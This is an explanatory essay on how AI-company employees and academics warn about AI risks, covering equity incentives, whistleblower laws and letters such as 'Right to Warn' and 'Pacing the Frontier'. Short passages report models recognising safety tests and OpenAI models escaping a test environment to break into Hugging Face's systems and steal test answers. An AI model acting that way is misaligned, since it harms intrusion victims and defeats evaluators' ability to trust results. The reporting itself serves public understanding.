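On 4 June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 others published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven of the 13 worked or had worked at OpenAI, and the other two at Google DeepMind. The academics Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed it.

The signatures show how free people felt to speak. Of the five signers who still worked at a frontier company, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind gave his name, but all four OpenAI employees signed anonymously. OpenAI had withdrawn its ban on criticism less than two weeks earlier, but the ban had applied to departing employees, so withdrawing it did little for current ones, who could still lose their jobs.

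The signers argued that AI companies know a great deal about the risks of their systems that they have little duty to share. Confidentiality agreements kept employees from filling the gap. They asked companies to promise four things:

1. No agreements that forbid criticism about risks, and no retaliation for such criticism through anyone's vested equity.
2. An anonymous way for current and former employees to raise concerns with the board, with regulators and with a suitable independent organisation.
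3. A culture of open criticism, in which staff may also take concerns to the public as long as they protect trade secrets.
4. No retaliation against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

The fourth request is the most radical because it would let employees decide when a company's own procedures had failed. The signers agreed that employees should first use an adequate anonymous channel, once one existed, but did not say who would judge whether a channel was adequate. A company could also reasonably worry that an employee would sincerely misjudge a risk and publish something useful to a rival or a criminal.

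### What the companies have changed

The companies have gone furthest on the first request. In July 2024, after OpenAI's retreat, the Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that some of Anthropic's severance agreements had also contained non-disparagement clauses. He said Anthropic was removing them from its standard agreements and would not enforce old ones against people who raised safety concerns, and that anyone who had signed one was free to say so.

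OpenAI's policy on raising concerns, published in October 2024, offers staff an anonymous hotline and forbids retaliation. Under xAI's 2025 risk framework, employees may take concerns about imminent threats to public safety to government agencies. These policies mostly protect reports to managers or officials, and none of the companies is known to have accepted the fourth request.

Meta has shown that a company can still enforce a ban on criticism. In March 2025 it used a clause in former policy director Sarah Wynn-Williams's 2017 severance agreement to obtain an emergency arbitration order barring her from promoting her critical memoir. The order made it harder for her to reach ordinary readers, but she still testified to a Senate subcommittee the next month.

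Employers can also restrict what their current researchers publish. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had tightened its internal review and introduced a six-month delay for papers on strategically important generative AI. Companies have ordinary commercial reasons for such rules, but a rule that protects a trade secret can also keep outsiders from learning about a weakness in a model.

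### How much money is at stake

Kokotajlo's $1.7 million now looks small for the industry. OpenAI's stock-based pay averaged $1.5 million per employee in 2025, according to Wall Street Journal figures relayed by Fortune (2026). Jim Wilson (2026), in *AI liquidity*, cites an estimate that the company let employees sell shares at least eight times in five years, for a total of more than $9 billion.

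More than 600 current and former employees took part in a $6.6 billion sale of OpenAI shares in October 2025, and about 75 of them sold the maximum of $30 million each, according to Augment's *OpenAI's $6.6B Tender* (2026). In August 2026 OpenAI bought back about $7 billion more in shares from current and former staff, according to a Chinese financial news report, 金融界's *传OpenAI回购70亿美元员工持股为潜在IPO做准备* (2026).

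Former staff were also eligible for a share sale in late 2024, as Sharon Goldman (2024) reported in *Hundreds of OpenAI's current and ex-employees are about to get a huge payday*. This suggests that OpenAI no longer excludes people from sales just for leaving, but it doesn't show how the company would treat a former employee who had become a prominent critic.

Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 at an offer price of $83 a share. Its prospectus lists about 1.77 billion shares that holders of employee options could buy and 1.03 billion shares promised as restricted stock units, which turn into shares as they vest. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (2026) multiplies the total by the offer price and divides by 5,300 employees to get an average of $43.9 million each.

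That average overstates what the typical employee has. Option holders have to pay for their shares, but at an average of $2.91 each, this lowers the figure by only about $1 million. Taxes lower it by much more. Some of the awards have not vested, and some may belong to people who have left. The main reason is that early employees hold far more than recent ones. *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO* (Cameron, 2026) cites an estimate that up to 2,800 employees hold more than $10 million and 600 hold more than $100 million. If so, the typical employee has something like $10 million, about a quarter of the average.

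Employees still hold enough for the share price to matter a great deal to them. Anthropic's shares closed at $97.17 on their first day and $88.30 on their second. An employee with the average holding of about 528,000 shares and options would have lost roughly $4.7 million on paper.

### Vesting and lock-up periods

Employees usually earn shares in instalments, often over four years, and when they leave they lose any they have not yet earned. Some companies also make new staff wait before the first instalment. OpenAI dropped its six-month wait in 2025, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Sets Record With $1.5 Million Average Stock Grants Per Employee*. After that change, a new employee who became alarmed after three months could resign with at least some equity.

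Unvested shares are probably a stronger reason for silence than vested ones. The leading companies have promised not to confiscate vested equity, but under ordinary share plans, an employee who resigns in protest or loses their job over a warning forfeits any unvested shares.

After a listing, insiders also have to wait for a lock-up period to end before they can sell all their shares. Anthropic let employees other than the founders sell up to 10% of their shares on the first day and will let them sell another 35% after it reports its 2026 results (Fore, *Anthropic's IPO is set to make the average employee worth over $40 million*, 2026). Even employees who sell as early as they can will therefore have more than half of their shares locked up until later in 2027. MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) gives the timetable for all holders, who can sell more shares about every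 two weeks after each earnings report.

Insider trading law also ties employees to the share price. Someone who learns of a serious danger that the company has not disclosed generally can't sell shares based on that knowledge. An employee who wants to warn the public therefore can't sell first and will share in any loss the warning causes. This makes employees less likely to give a damaging warning, though it makes the warning more believable if they do.

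### Silence or alarm?

Whether AI employees profit from raising alarm depends on what they warn about. Sceptics sometimes say that they do profit, because warning that a product could end the world implies that it is powerful.

An employee who reports that their company's model failed a safety test, or that managers ignored the result, is likely to hurt the share price. Warning that AI in general could be catastrophic may help or hurt it, because the warning may persuade investors that the technology is valuable and legislators that they should restrict it. Calling rival companies careless promotes the employee's own company. An employee with $10 million in shares therefore has a financial reason to keep quiet about their employer's faults, and perhaps to raise alarm about other companies' faults.

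Anthropic's listing gives some evidence about general alarm, since the company had to describe its views to prospective shareholders. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company told them its position on safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action". In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), who read the filing closely, complains that it mentions the risk of human extinction only briefly and plays down the danger "quite a lot".

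If Anthropic's managers had thought that fear helped sell shares, they might have stressed it here. They seem to have decided that investors would prefer a normal company. This is evidence against the simplest version of the sceptics' claim, but years of public warnings may already have helped make Anthropic famous.

One employee's opinion rarely moves a share price, so speaking out may have little direct financial effect. The speaker's reputation with the employer and colleagues matters more, because it affects future share grants and promotion. Large holdings can also make it easier to speak, since an employee who has sold $10 million of shares can live without a salary and afford a lawyer. But Oppenheimer had plenty of job offers in 1945 and still guarded his position as an adviser. A rich AI researcher may similarly be more afraid of losing access to the newest models than of losing pay.

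Anthropic treats money as a possible source of bias. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the trust that elects most of the company's directors as a body of "financially disinterested trustees". Employees get a special class of shares with votes on a few matters, and Mowshowitz concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. People with large holdings could then outvote trustees whom Anthropic chose partly because they had no holdings.

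### Why ordinary whistleblower law falls short

American whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report lawbreaking. California's general statute covers any employee who reasonably believes someone has broken a law and tells a government agency, a supervisor or a colleague with authority to investigate. The federal Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects employees of listed companies who report fraud against shareholders. Anthropic's staff gained that protection when the company listed, and Google's and Meta's already had it. A company that lied to investors about safety might be committing such fraud, so Sarbanes-Oxley could cover some warnings about AI.

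A company can do something very dangerous without breaking any law. Suppose managers learn that a new model has a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe, describe the risk accurately to anyone entitled to ask, and release it. If no statute forbids the release, an employee who objects has no violation to report. The "Right to Warn" signers gave this as their main reason for asking companies for promises instead of relying on existing law.

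Federal trade secret law protects people who reveal a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, but only if they do it to report or investigate a suspected violation of law.

### California's SB 53

California addressed part of this problem in the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect on 1 January 2026. The act applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These developers may not punish a covered employee for reporting a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety that results from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law. They also may not use a contract to prevent such a report.

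The act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or to more than $1 billion in damage. The model must do so in certain ways, such as by helping someone make a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control. An employee who thinks a chatbot is making thousands of teenagers depressed would have to rely on other laws.

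Under California's SB 53, the protection for reporting dangers covers only employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Suppose two people at a Californian company learn that a model can help to make a biological weapon. One works on the safety team, and the act protects her if she tells the state's Attorney General. The other works on making training faster and found out by accident. He has much less protection unless he can show that the company broke a law. The company might have done so by ignoring the safety framework that the act requires large developers to publish and follow.

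SB 53 protects neither of them if they call a newspaper. The act covers reports to the Attorney General, federal authorities, and managers or colleagues who can deal with the problem. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it. This puts part of the signers' second request into law for these companies.

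### The federal bill

Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025) in May 2025 with sponsors from both parties. It would offer broader protection than California's law, covering current and former employees and contractors, whatever their jobs, who report security lapses, violations of federal law, or a company's failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. They could report to federal regulators, law enforcement, Congress or their own managers, and contracts could not waive these protections.

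In *Grassley Introduces AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, Senator Chuck Grassley's office argues that restrictive severance and nondisclosure agreements discourage AI employees from speaking even to Congress. The office later counted 22 groups that had written in support of the bill. The Senate referred the bill to a committee the day it was introduced, but Legisletter's tracking page, *S. 1792*, lists no later step. If Congress does not pass the bill before the session ends in January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

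### Europe

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. An employee who reports that a developer is knowingly leaving a serious danger unaddressed may therefore be reporting a breach of the law. Since 2 August 2026, the EU's whistleblower directive has expressly covered breaches of the act. The directive protects employees, former employees, contractors and job applicants. The EU's AI Office has also run an anonymous reporting tool since November 2025.

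The EU's whistleblower directive also protects some warnings to the public. Whistleblowers may go public if the authorities have failed to act in time, or if they have good reason to think that the danger to the public is imminent or obvious. The conditions are strict, and a whistleblower who misjudges them could lose protection. It is unclear how much the directive would help someone working in San Francisco under an American contract.

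Britain, where Google DeepMind has its headquarters, has protected reports of danger to health or safety since the 1990s, even if no one has broken a law. British law also allows public disclosure in limited circumstances.

| Law | Who it protects | For reporting what | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's general statute | Any employee | A suspected violation of law | Government agencies, supervisors, colleagues who can investigate |
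| Sarbanes-Oxley Act | Employees of listed companies | Fraud against shareholders | Federal agencies, Congress, supervisors |
| SB 53 | Employees responsible for critical safety risks | A catastrophic danger or a violation of SB 53 | California's Attorney General, federal authorities, managers, colleagues who can act |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (not yet law) | Current and former employees, contractors | Violations, security lapses, serious dangers | Federal agencies, Congress, managers |
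| EU directive and AI Act | Current and former workers, contractors, applicants | Breaches of the AI Act | Company channels, authorities and, in some cases, the public |

American law protects an employee who warns an official much more than one who warns the public. This may be sensible, since an official can examine secret evidence without publishing it. But the employee then depends on the official to act, and the public may never hear the warning.

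### How this compares with nuclear secrecy

The atomic scientists risked prison if they revealed secrets about the bomb, whereas an AI employee who breaks a nondisclosure agreement usually risks being sued and losing their career. Nuclear secrecy also covered more ideas, since a physicist's own unpublished thoughts about weapon design could count as restricted data, while a company can normally claim only what its employee learned or made at work.

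Nuclear secrecy law did not forbid opinions. A physicist who knew the design of the bomb could say publicly that the government was leading the country to ruin, as long as he kept the design secret. Under OpenAI's old agreement, a former employee could not criticize the company in this way, even if every fact in the argument came from a newspaper.

The government could still punish scientists for their opinions by revoking their clearances, as it did with Oppenheimer. An AI company can similarly punish a critic on its staff by firing them, which also ends their access to new models and forfeits their unvested shares. Companies can change the rules much faster than governments can. OpenAI dropped its ban on criticism within a week of bad publicity, whereas the atomic scientists had to persuade Congress. But a company's voluntary promise is also easier to withdraw, so an employee who may want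 to speak in two years has to guess whether it will still be in force.

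## Warnings from AI researchers who left companies or never joined

Critics who have left the AI companies, or never worked for one, most resemble the atomic scientists as they are popularly remembered. They can speak without an employer's approval. But some still own shares, depend on donors or are bound by old contracts, and none sees the newest models before release unless a company gives them access.

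### Hinton, Bengio and Russell

Geoffrey Hinton did much of the research behind today's neural networks while at the University of Toronto. Google paid $44 million for a company he had formed with two students, according to Startup Daily's *AI ‘godfather’ Geoffrey Hinton pulls the pin with Google* (2023), and he then worked for Google part-time for a decade. He resigned in May 2023, at 75. The New York Times reported that he had not signed that spring's open letters about AI because he did not want to criticise Google or other companies publicly until he had quit.

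Hinton denied that he had left Google to attack it. He wrote that he wanted to talk about the dangers of AI "without considering how this impacts Google" and that the company had "acted very responsibly" (DW's *AI 'godfather' quits Google and voices fears about the field* (2023)). He did not mention a contract that silenced him, and the restraint he described was closer to tact. Other employees presumably hold back for the same reason without saying so.

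Hinton was past the usual retirement age and had already sold his company, so he gave up less by leaving than Daniel Kokotajlo, who was ready to lose most of what he owned. Hinton's change of mind is better evidence of his sincerity than his departure. He had thought that AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or more, but said in 2023 that he no longer believed this, although it meant regretting part of his life's work. His forecasting record is mixed. In 2016 he said people should stop training radiologists because AI would do better than them within five years, or perhaps ten. Hospitals kept hiring radiologists, and he later conceded that he had spoken too broadly.

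Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton, has never worked for a frontier company. He began warning about catastrophic risks in 2023, testified to the US Senate that summer and now chairs the International AI Safety Report. Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, who co-wrote the standard AI textbook, had already been warning for years, while few senior academics agreed with him. He has also campaigned against autonomous weapons for a decade.

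### The statements of 2023 and 2025

All three signed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement of 30 May 2023, which called for treating the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. They also signed the Future of Life Institute's October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence (AI that outperforms people at nearly all mental work) until scientists broadly agreed that it would be safe and the public strongly supported it.

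| Signatories | 2023 statement | 2025 statement |
|---|---|---|
| Academics | More than 100 professors of AI | Hinton, Bengio, Russell and many others |
| Heads of frontier companies | Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei | None |
| Other frontier company staff | Many, some of them very senior | Few |
| People outside AI | Mostly experts on other risks, and some politicians | Politicians, retired officers, clergy and celebrities |

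Exact percentages would mean little, because the lists give only the job each person chose to state. Hinton, for example, appeared on the 2023 list as an emeritus professor, weeks after leaving Google.

The 2023 list opened with Hinton and Bengio, but the executives came next, and The New York Times announced a warning from "industry leaders". The executives' signatures made the statement much bigger news, since the people building the technology were saying it might kill everyone. The signatures also made it easy for sceptics to reply that the companies were advertising the power of their products or hoping for regulation that would burden smaller rivals. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, described the statement as a "coming-out" for leaders who had voiced such fears only in private.

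Both readings are possible because the executives gave up so little by signing a sentence that did not require any company to act. The 2025 statement would have required them to stop working on something they were openly trying to build, and none of the three signed it. The professors were more consistent, though a professor would lose far less from a ban than Altman would.

### Leike and OpenAI

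Jan Leike co-led OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI much more capable than people. OpenAI had promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by July 2023. Leike resigned in May 2024 and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get enough computing power.

Leike gave no figures, and outsiders had no way to measure the shortfall. Fortune magazine reported soon afterwards, citing unnamed sources, that the team never received its promised share. Altman, the head of OpenAI, replied to Leike and agreed that the company had "a lot more to do". His acceptance of the general complaint is unusually good support for a warning, but it did not establish how badly OpenAI had treated the team.

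Leike joined Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, less than two weeks later. The move doesn't invalidate what he had reported about his own team, but he has been a competitor's employee for anything he has said about OpenAI since then.

### Coxon and Anthropic

Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, had spent three years there and at OpenAI working on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns its general abilities from enormous amounts of data. In the posts announcing his resignation, he argued that both companies were irresponsible because OpenAI's staff had not grasped what was at stake for civilisation, while Anthropic's understood the risks but were "locked in a race to get there first" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*). Axios reported in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026)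 that he also said executives and senior researchers softened their language for the press and sounded more afraid in private.

Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos without telling his colleagues why. By contrast, Huamani (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* that Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, although the figure probably counts views, and many people will have looked more than once. Five days later, *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) put the total at 169 million views, 28 times as many as for Leike's resignation.

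Coxon's evidence was mostly a report of what his colleagues believed, which two senior researchers still at Anthropic publicly confirmed. He had much less to say about misconduct. He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to keep up with competitors, but he expected the pressure to race to make it do so later. His charge of irresponsibility therefore rests on the view that racing is itself reckless. That may well be right, but four months inside Anthropic did not make him much better able to judge it than anyone else who follows the industry.

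He was a better witness on a smaller point. He said that models often recognise when someone is testing them, and that this was "just a daily fact of working with these AIs". If so, good behaviour in a safety test is weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere. Outsiders can also check whether released models recognise tests.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him". He then published a plan under which the company would keep building, as paddo complains. Coxon named no particular model, test or meeting, and readers can't tell whether confidentiality prevented him or he had nothing more specific to report.

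Forlini (2026), who covers AI for Fortune, objected that the warning included no advice on what anyone should do about the danger. This made the warning less useful, but it does not affect whether the warning was right.

Some sceptics dismiss talk of extinction as marketing, as the Associated Press noted in Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). Coxon's case fits that view poorly, because he gave up all his Anthropic equity by leaving after four months, when employees must stay six before any shares vest. He still owns OpenAI equity and could in theory profit if his posts hurt Anthropic, but he criticised OpenAI at least as harshly.

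It's hard to know how much difference Coxon made by himself. *AISN #81*, an issue of the Center for AI Safety's newsletter (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), describes a surge of public attention to AI risk after his posts, but adds that company heads contributed to it by calling for a slowdown during the same days. OpenAI and Anthropic had announced that summer that their models had broken out of test environments and into real computer systems, so people who read Coxon in September already had a reason besides his word to take him seriously.

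### Turner, Liguori and Google

On 27 April 2026 Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its AI on secret networks. Hours earlier, more than 600 employees had publicly asked the company to refuse, according to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'*. Alex Turner, a research scientist who worked on alignment at Google DeepMind, left in June and published a detailed account of his attempts to prevent the deal.

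In *Why I left Google DeepMind*, Turner (2026) says that Google handed over its AI with no binding restriction on autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. He had drafted 25 pages of alternative contract terms and sent them to Hassabis, who passed them to senior policy staff. Turner says the staff never evaluated the terms.

Readers can check much of Turner's account. DeepMind's 2018 pledge not to support autonomous weapons is public, and so is the 2025 revision in which Google deleted its bans on weapons and surveillance. In *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*, Turner compares both with Hassabis's later remark that "nothing's changed about our principles". Turner has also published a general version of his proposal. His claims about the deal itself are harder to verify because he relies on press reports of its terms.

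Turner's argument about Jeff Dean, then Google's chief scientist and a signer of the 2018 pledge, is weaker. Turner guesses that Dean never threatened to resign, because a threat from someone so valuable would have produced at least one binding term. But Google might have refused. Turner won't describe the lunch where he made his case to Dean, and he has kept most of an internal petition private because he promised its signers he would. When Dean left in August, Turner added a note saying that the departure honoured the pledge, but admitted that nothing public connected it to the deal. Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026) reported that Dean was leaving to found a start-up.

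Turner also accuses the best-known academic critics of failing when it mattered. In February 2026 the Pentagon threatened to punish Anthropic unless it dropped its refusal to allow autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Turner was in Paris at a conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, whose steering committee Russell chairs. He asked Russell and Bengio to make public statements. Bengio's office declined without giving a reason. Russell called the Pentagon's conduct an "extortion racket" from the stage, and the association promised to poll its members, but no poll or statement followed.

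This is only Turner's account. An association may have good reasons not to issue a statement within two days, though Turner points out that it had two more months before Google signed. The charge is weakest against Hinton, since Turner never says that anyone reached him, and Hinton had criticised Google's change of policy on military AI in 2025. Turner suspects that fear of the Trump administration is part of the explanation. If so, the situation resembles that of the physicists of the 1950s, whose university posts did not protect them from the government either.

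Sofia Liguori, a research engineer in London, resigned in October over Google's contracts with the American and Israeli militaries. She had joined DeepMind in 2023 to work on routing electricity more efficiently, according to *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026). She told the BBC that her contract in principle forbids her to criticise Google for the rest of her life, in an interview quoted in Slashdot's *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military* (2026). She argued that she could still speak because stating facts is not criticism. If her description of the contract is accurate, Google still uses the kind of term that OpenAI dropped after its own was exposed in 2024.

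Google told the BBC that it reviews public-sector contracts through a consistent process, offers staff safe ways to raise concerns and forbids retaliation. It did not say what the Pentagon is forbidden to do with Google's models.

Neither Turner nor Liguori had much inside knowledge of how the military would use Google's AI. Turner learned of the deal late at night from a group chat, because Google never announced it to staff. Andreas Kirsch, a DeepMind researcher who also resigned in October, could say only that Google "seems" to have no right to veto the Pentagon's uses. They could describe firsthand how managers handled objections, but they knew little more about the contract than newspaper readers did. The Army had similarly limited what scientists at Oak Ridge knew by keeping them to their own narrow tasks.

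### Who pays the critics

People who leave still need an income. Turner wrote that he was unemployed and had declined an approach from OpenAI's safety team. Ilya Sutskever led the Superalignment team with Leike and left OpenAI in the same week. He then founded Safe Superintelligence, which markets itself on safety. He may be sincere, but he benefits if investors think other companies' AI is dangerous.

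Academic critics depend more on donors, and some of their main donors have also invested in building AI. In 2025 Bengio founded LawZero, a nonprofit research group that aims to build AI which can give reliable answers without pursuing goals of its own. It began with about $30 million from donors including Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, Open Philanthropy and Schmidt Sciences. Open Philanthropy also gave $5.6 million to launch Russell's research centre at Berkeley in 2016. Tallinn led Anthropic's first big investment round in 2021. Dustin Moskovitz, Open Philanthropy's main funder, and Eric Schmidt, who set up Schmidt Sciences, also invested in that round.

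It isn't clear which way this would push anyone. An investor in Anthropic might welcome rules that hurt its rivals more, but would probably lose heavily from the ban on superintelligence that Bengio and Russell endorsed. Both men were also warning about AI before these donors funded their institutes, so the money can't have created their opinions. It's more likely to affect whom the public hears, because a professor with a grant can hire staff, hold conferences and train students, and one who thinks the danger is exaggerated would need to find another donor to do the same.

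Donors also backed Timnit Gebru, whom Google forced out in 2020. She opened her own institute a year later with $3.7 million from foundations including Ford and MacArthur, which have long funded work on social justice. Yann LeCun, the most prominent scientist to reject the catastrophic warnings, was Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025 as well as a professor at New York University. Anyone who discounts Bengio's warnings because of his donors should be at least as skeptical of LeCun's view because of his Meta salary.

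### How quickly inside knowledge ages

Coxon's knowledge of OpenAI was already old when he posted. According to Nolan, OpenAI told reporters on the day Coxon resigned from Anthropic that on 28 August it had started training a model significantly more powerful than its best public one. Coxon had left OpenAI about four months before, so he is unlikely to have seen anything of that model. Hinton left Google more than three years ago.

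Some of what insiders know stays useful longer. Leike's account of how OpenAI divided up its computing power remained some evidence of the company's priorities even after the models changed. Turner's record of unanswered messages, with dates, will still be useful in a few years if the same managers are in charge. The general arguments hardly go out of date, but outsiders can make them just as well.

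Forecasts are different because anyone can eventually check them. Josh Engels left Google DeepMind's AGI safety team in September 2026 and warned that AI could cause "immense harm" within five years (Hindustan Times, *Google DeepMind researcher quits with grim warning on AI causing ‘immense harm’*, 2026). Bilal Chughtai, who resigned at about the same time, thinks AI may be improving faster than research on how to align it (Kanchwala, *'AI Has The Potential To Kill Us All'*, 2026). People will know by 2031 whether such harm occurred, if they can agree on what counts as immense. If it hasn't, that would be only weak evidence against Engels's warning, which was only that AI could cause such harm.

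### Academics who reject the warnings

Many academics think these warnings are wrong or unhelpful. When the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause in training in March 2023, Gebru and her co-authors on *Stochastic Parrots* replied that the call ignored current harms, such as the exploitation of workers, the taking of other people's data and the concentration of power in a few firms. They argued that talk of powerful digital minds also helps the companies, because it makes their products sound impressive and draws attention away from the people responsible for them.

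In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton expect AI to change the world over decades, as electricity did, because organisations are slow to adopt new methods even when the technology improves quickly. This would give people time to find and fix failures. They also worry that drastic measures against superintelligence, such as restricting who may build advanced AI, would concentrate power and make society less able to cope with accidents. In 2023 LeCun called the fear that AI would take over the world "preposterously ridiculous".

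The claim that AI poses little danger has become harder to defend since the summer of 2026, when models broke into real systems without being asked. These incidents count against treating loss of control as pure science fiction, though they don't show that extinction is likely. They also happened faster than most people would have expected from a gradual account.

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether such warnings distract people from immediate harms, in experiments published in 2025 with more than 10,000 people in Britain and the United States. Reading about existential risk made participants more worried about it, but no less worried about immediate harms. This is fairly good evidence about the public, but the critics could still be right about legislators, who have limited time, and funders, who have limited money.

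Some researchers who resign warn about nearer-term harms. Zoe Hitzig left OpenAI in early 2026 over its plans to put advertising in ChatGPT. In an article quoted by BBC News, she wrote that people tell chatbots about their illnesses, relationships and beliefs, and that advertising built on that record could manipulate them in ways nobody yet understands. Anyone who has used a chatbot can judge how much they have told it, so accepting her warning takes less trust in the speaker than accepting Coxon's.

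Biddle contrasts Liguori, who objected to current contracts, with the researchers who quit over fears of an AI apocalypse. Turner spent his career working to prevent such a catastrophe but resigned over current contracts, and he thinks the two problems are connected. He argues that reading a model's written reasoning is one of the best available ways to catch it deceiving people, but that an isolated military network may have nobody trained to do this. He is guessing about how Google installs its models on such networks, and the people who know are not allowed to correct him if he is wrong.

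## Warnings from AI researchers still on the payroll

Employees who stay at a frontier AI company keep seeing its newest models, but they could lose their jobs and unvested shares if they offend it. The largest public warning from such employees came on 28 July 2026, when more than a thousand of them published the open letter "Pacing the Frontier". About three-quarters of the first signers worked for companies that endorsed the letter, so it is hard to tell how far they were speaking for themselves.

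### What the signers asked for

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a signed statement, said that the leading companies believed they might be close to automating AI research. It said that AI could then improve faster than people could understand or control it, but that competition discouraged any company or country from slowing down alone. It asked the US government to back an international effort to create "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

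The AI workers did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, said they wanted the option of a pause without wanting a pause itself (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

Their main fear was that AI models would design and train their own successors. If the first such generation took 12 months to build and each one halved the time needed for the next, the following three would take six months, three months and six weeks. People would then have very little time to test each model before its replacement arrived. Nobody knows whether progress would speed up like this, but the example shows why the signers cared about the pace of development as well as what companies release.

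A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to the test. Hugging Face had detected the intrusion and reported it to law enforcement before OpenAI connected the intrusion to its test. Hugging Face later counted about 17,600 actions by the intruding agent over two and a half days, according to The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026). The public therefore had evidence from the victim as well as from the industry's employees.

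The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* pointed out that the signers' views differed widely. Danny Sawyer of Google thought that pacing could do more harm than good, but preferred a planned attempt to a panicked one. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not think the current pace was dangerous. Micah Carroll of OpenAI thought the world might soon need a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban. A signature is therefore evidence that someone wanted the option to slow down, but not of how likely they thought a disaster was.

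### Who signed

akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, a copy of the list posted on a site for sharing code, counted 1,134 signers on the first day. Anthropic had 533 of them, OpenAI 330, Google 191 and Meta 62. By 2 August the total was 1,324, according to the programmer Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*.

On the first day, 867 people gave a name and 267 signed anonymously. Readers can look up most of the named signers, but they have to trust the organisers that an entry such as "Anonymous, Google" belongs to a Google employee. The organisers seem not to have been entirely strict about the list. One signer worked for EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, although the heading described all the signers as employees of frontier companies. An OpenAI employee known online as Roon gave a real name, but the organisers printed the pseudonym because they thought it was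 cooler.

Andrew Trask estimated the share of each company's staff who had signed by that evening, using headcounts from LinkedIn. Mowshowitz (2026) reproduces the figures in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

| Company | Signers | Staff according to LinkedIn | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

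LinkedIn profiles are self-reported, so counts based on them can miss some employees and include others who have left. The figure for Anthropic is probably about right, since financial reporters put its staff at 5,300 in November. The figure for Google is much less reliable. Trask seems to have counted signers from anywhere in Google, including its cloud business, but Google has well over 100,000 employees. The true share is much lower than 1.9% for the whole company, or somewhat lower for DeepMind alone.

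It is also hard to tell from the percentages what share of researchers signed, because the signers included recruiters, salespeople and a content producer. Mowshowitz thinks the share was much higher among the best-known people, and the list supports this, since it included the chief scientists of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Most employees did not sign, but some may never have seen the letter, and others may have disliked its wording or had no strong opinion.

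Some of the most useful evidence is in the 70 comments that signers added. Nicholas Joseph, who leads pretraining at Anthropic, wrote that the models were doing more of the work every month, including designing and analysing experiments, and that he was not sure where this would stop. Alex Cloud, also of Anthropic, had written his own code a year earlier but now gave Claude instructions and let it run the experiments. These are first-hand reports, although they also make Anthropic's product sound impressive. Outside programmers can check part of them with the models that Anthropic sells, but not how much an unreleased model speeds up Anthropic's research.

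### Dissent or company policy

Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter within hours. Altman told reporters the next day that OpenAI had helped shape its language, Axios reported. On 4 June, nearly eight weeks before the letter, Anthropic had called for a globally coordinated way to pause AI development, so its employees were asking for something their employer already supported. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also signed the letter.

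At those two companies, the letter looks much more like company policy than dissent. The Standard's *Tech employees call for US backed global effort to manage risks* reports that two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, supported the letter, so it was not purely a corporate project. Employees may also have persuaded their companies to adopt the policy. But outsiders can't see those conversations, and they can't tell whether an employee who publicly agrees with the boss is sincere or just finds it convenient.

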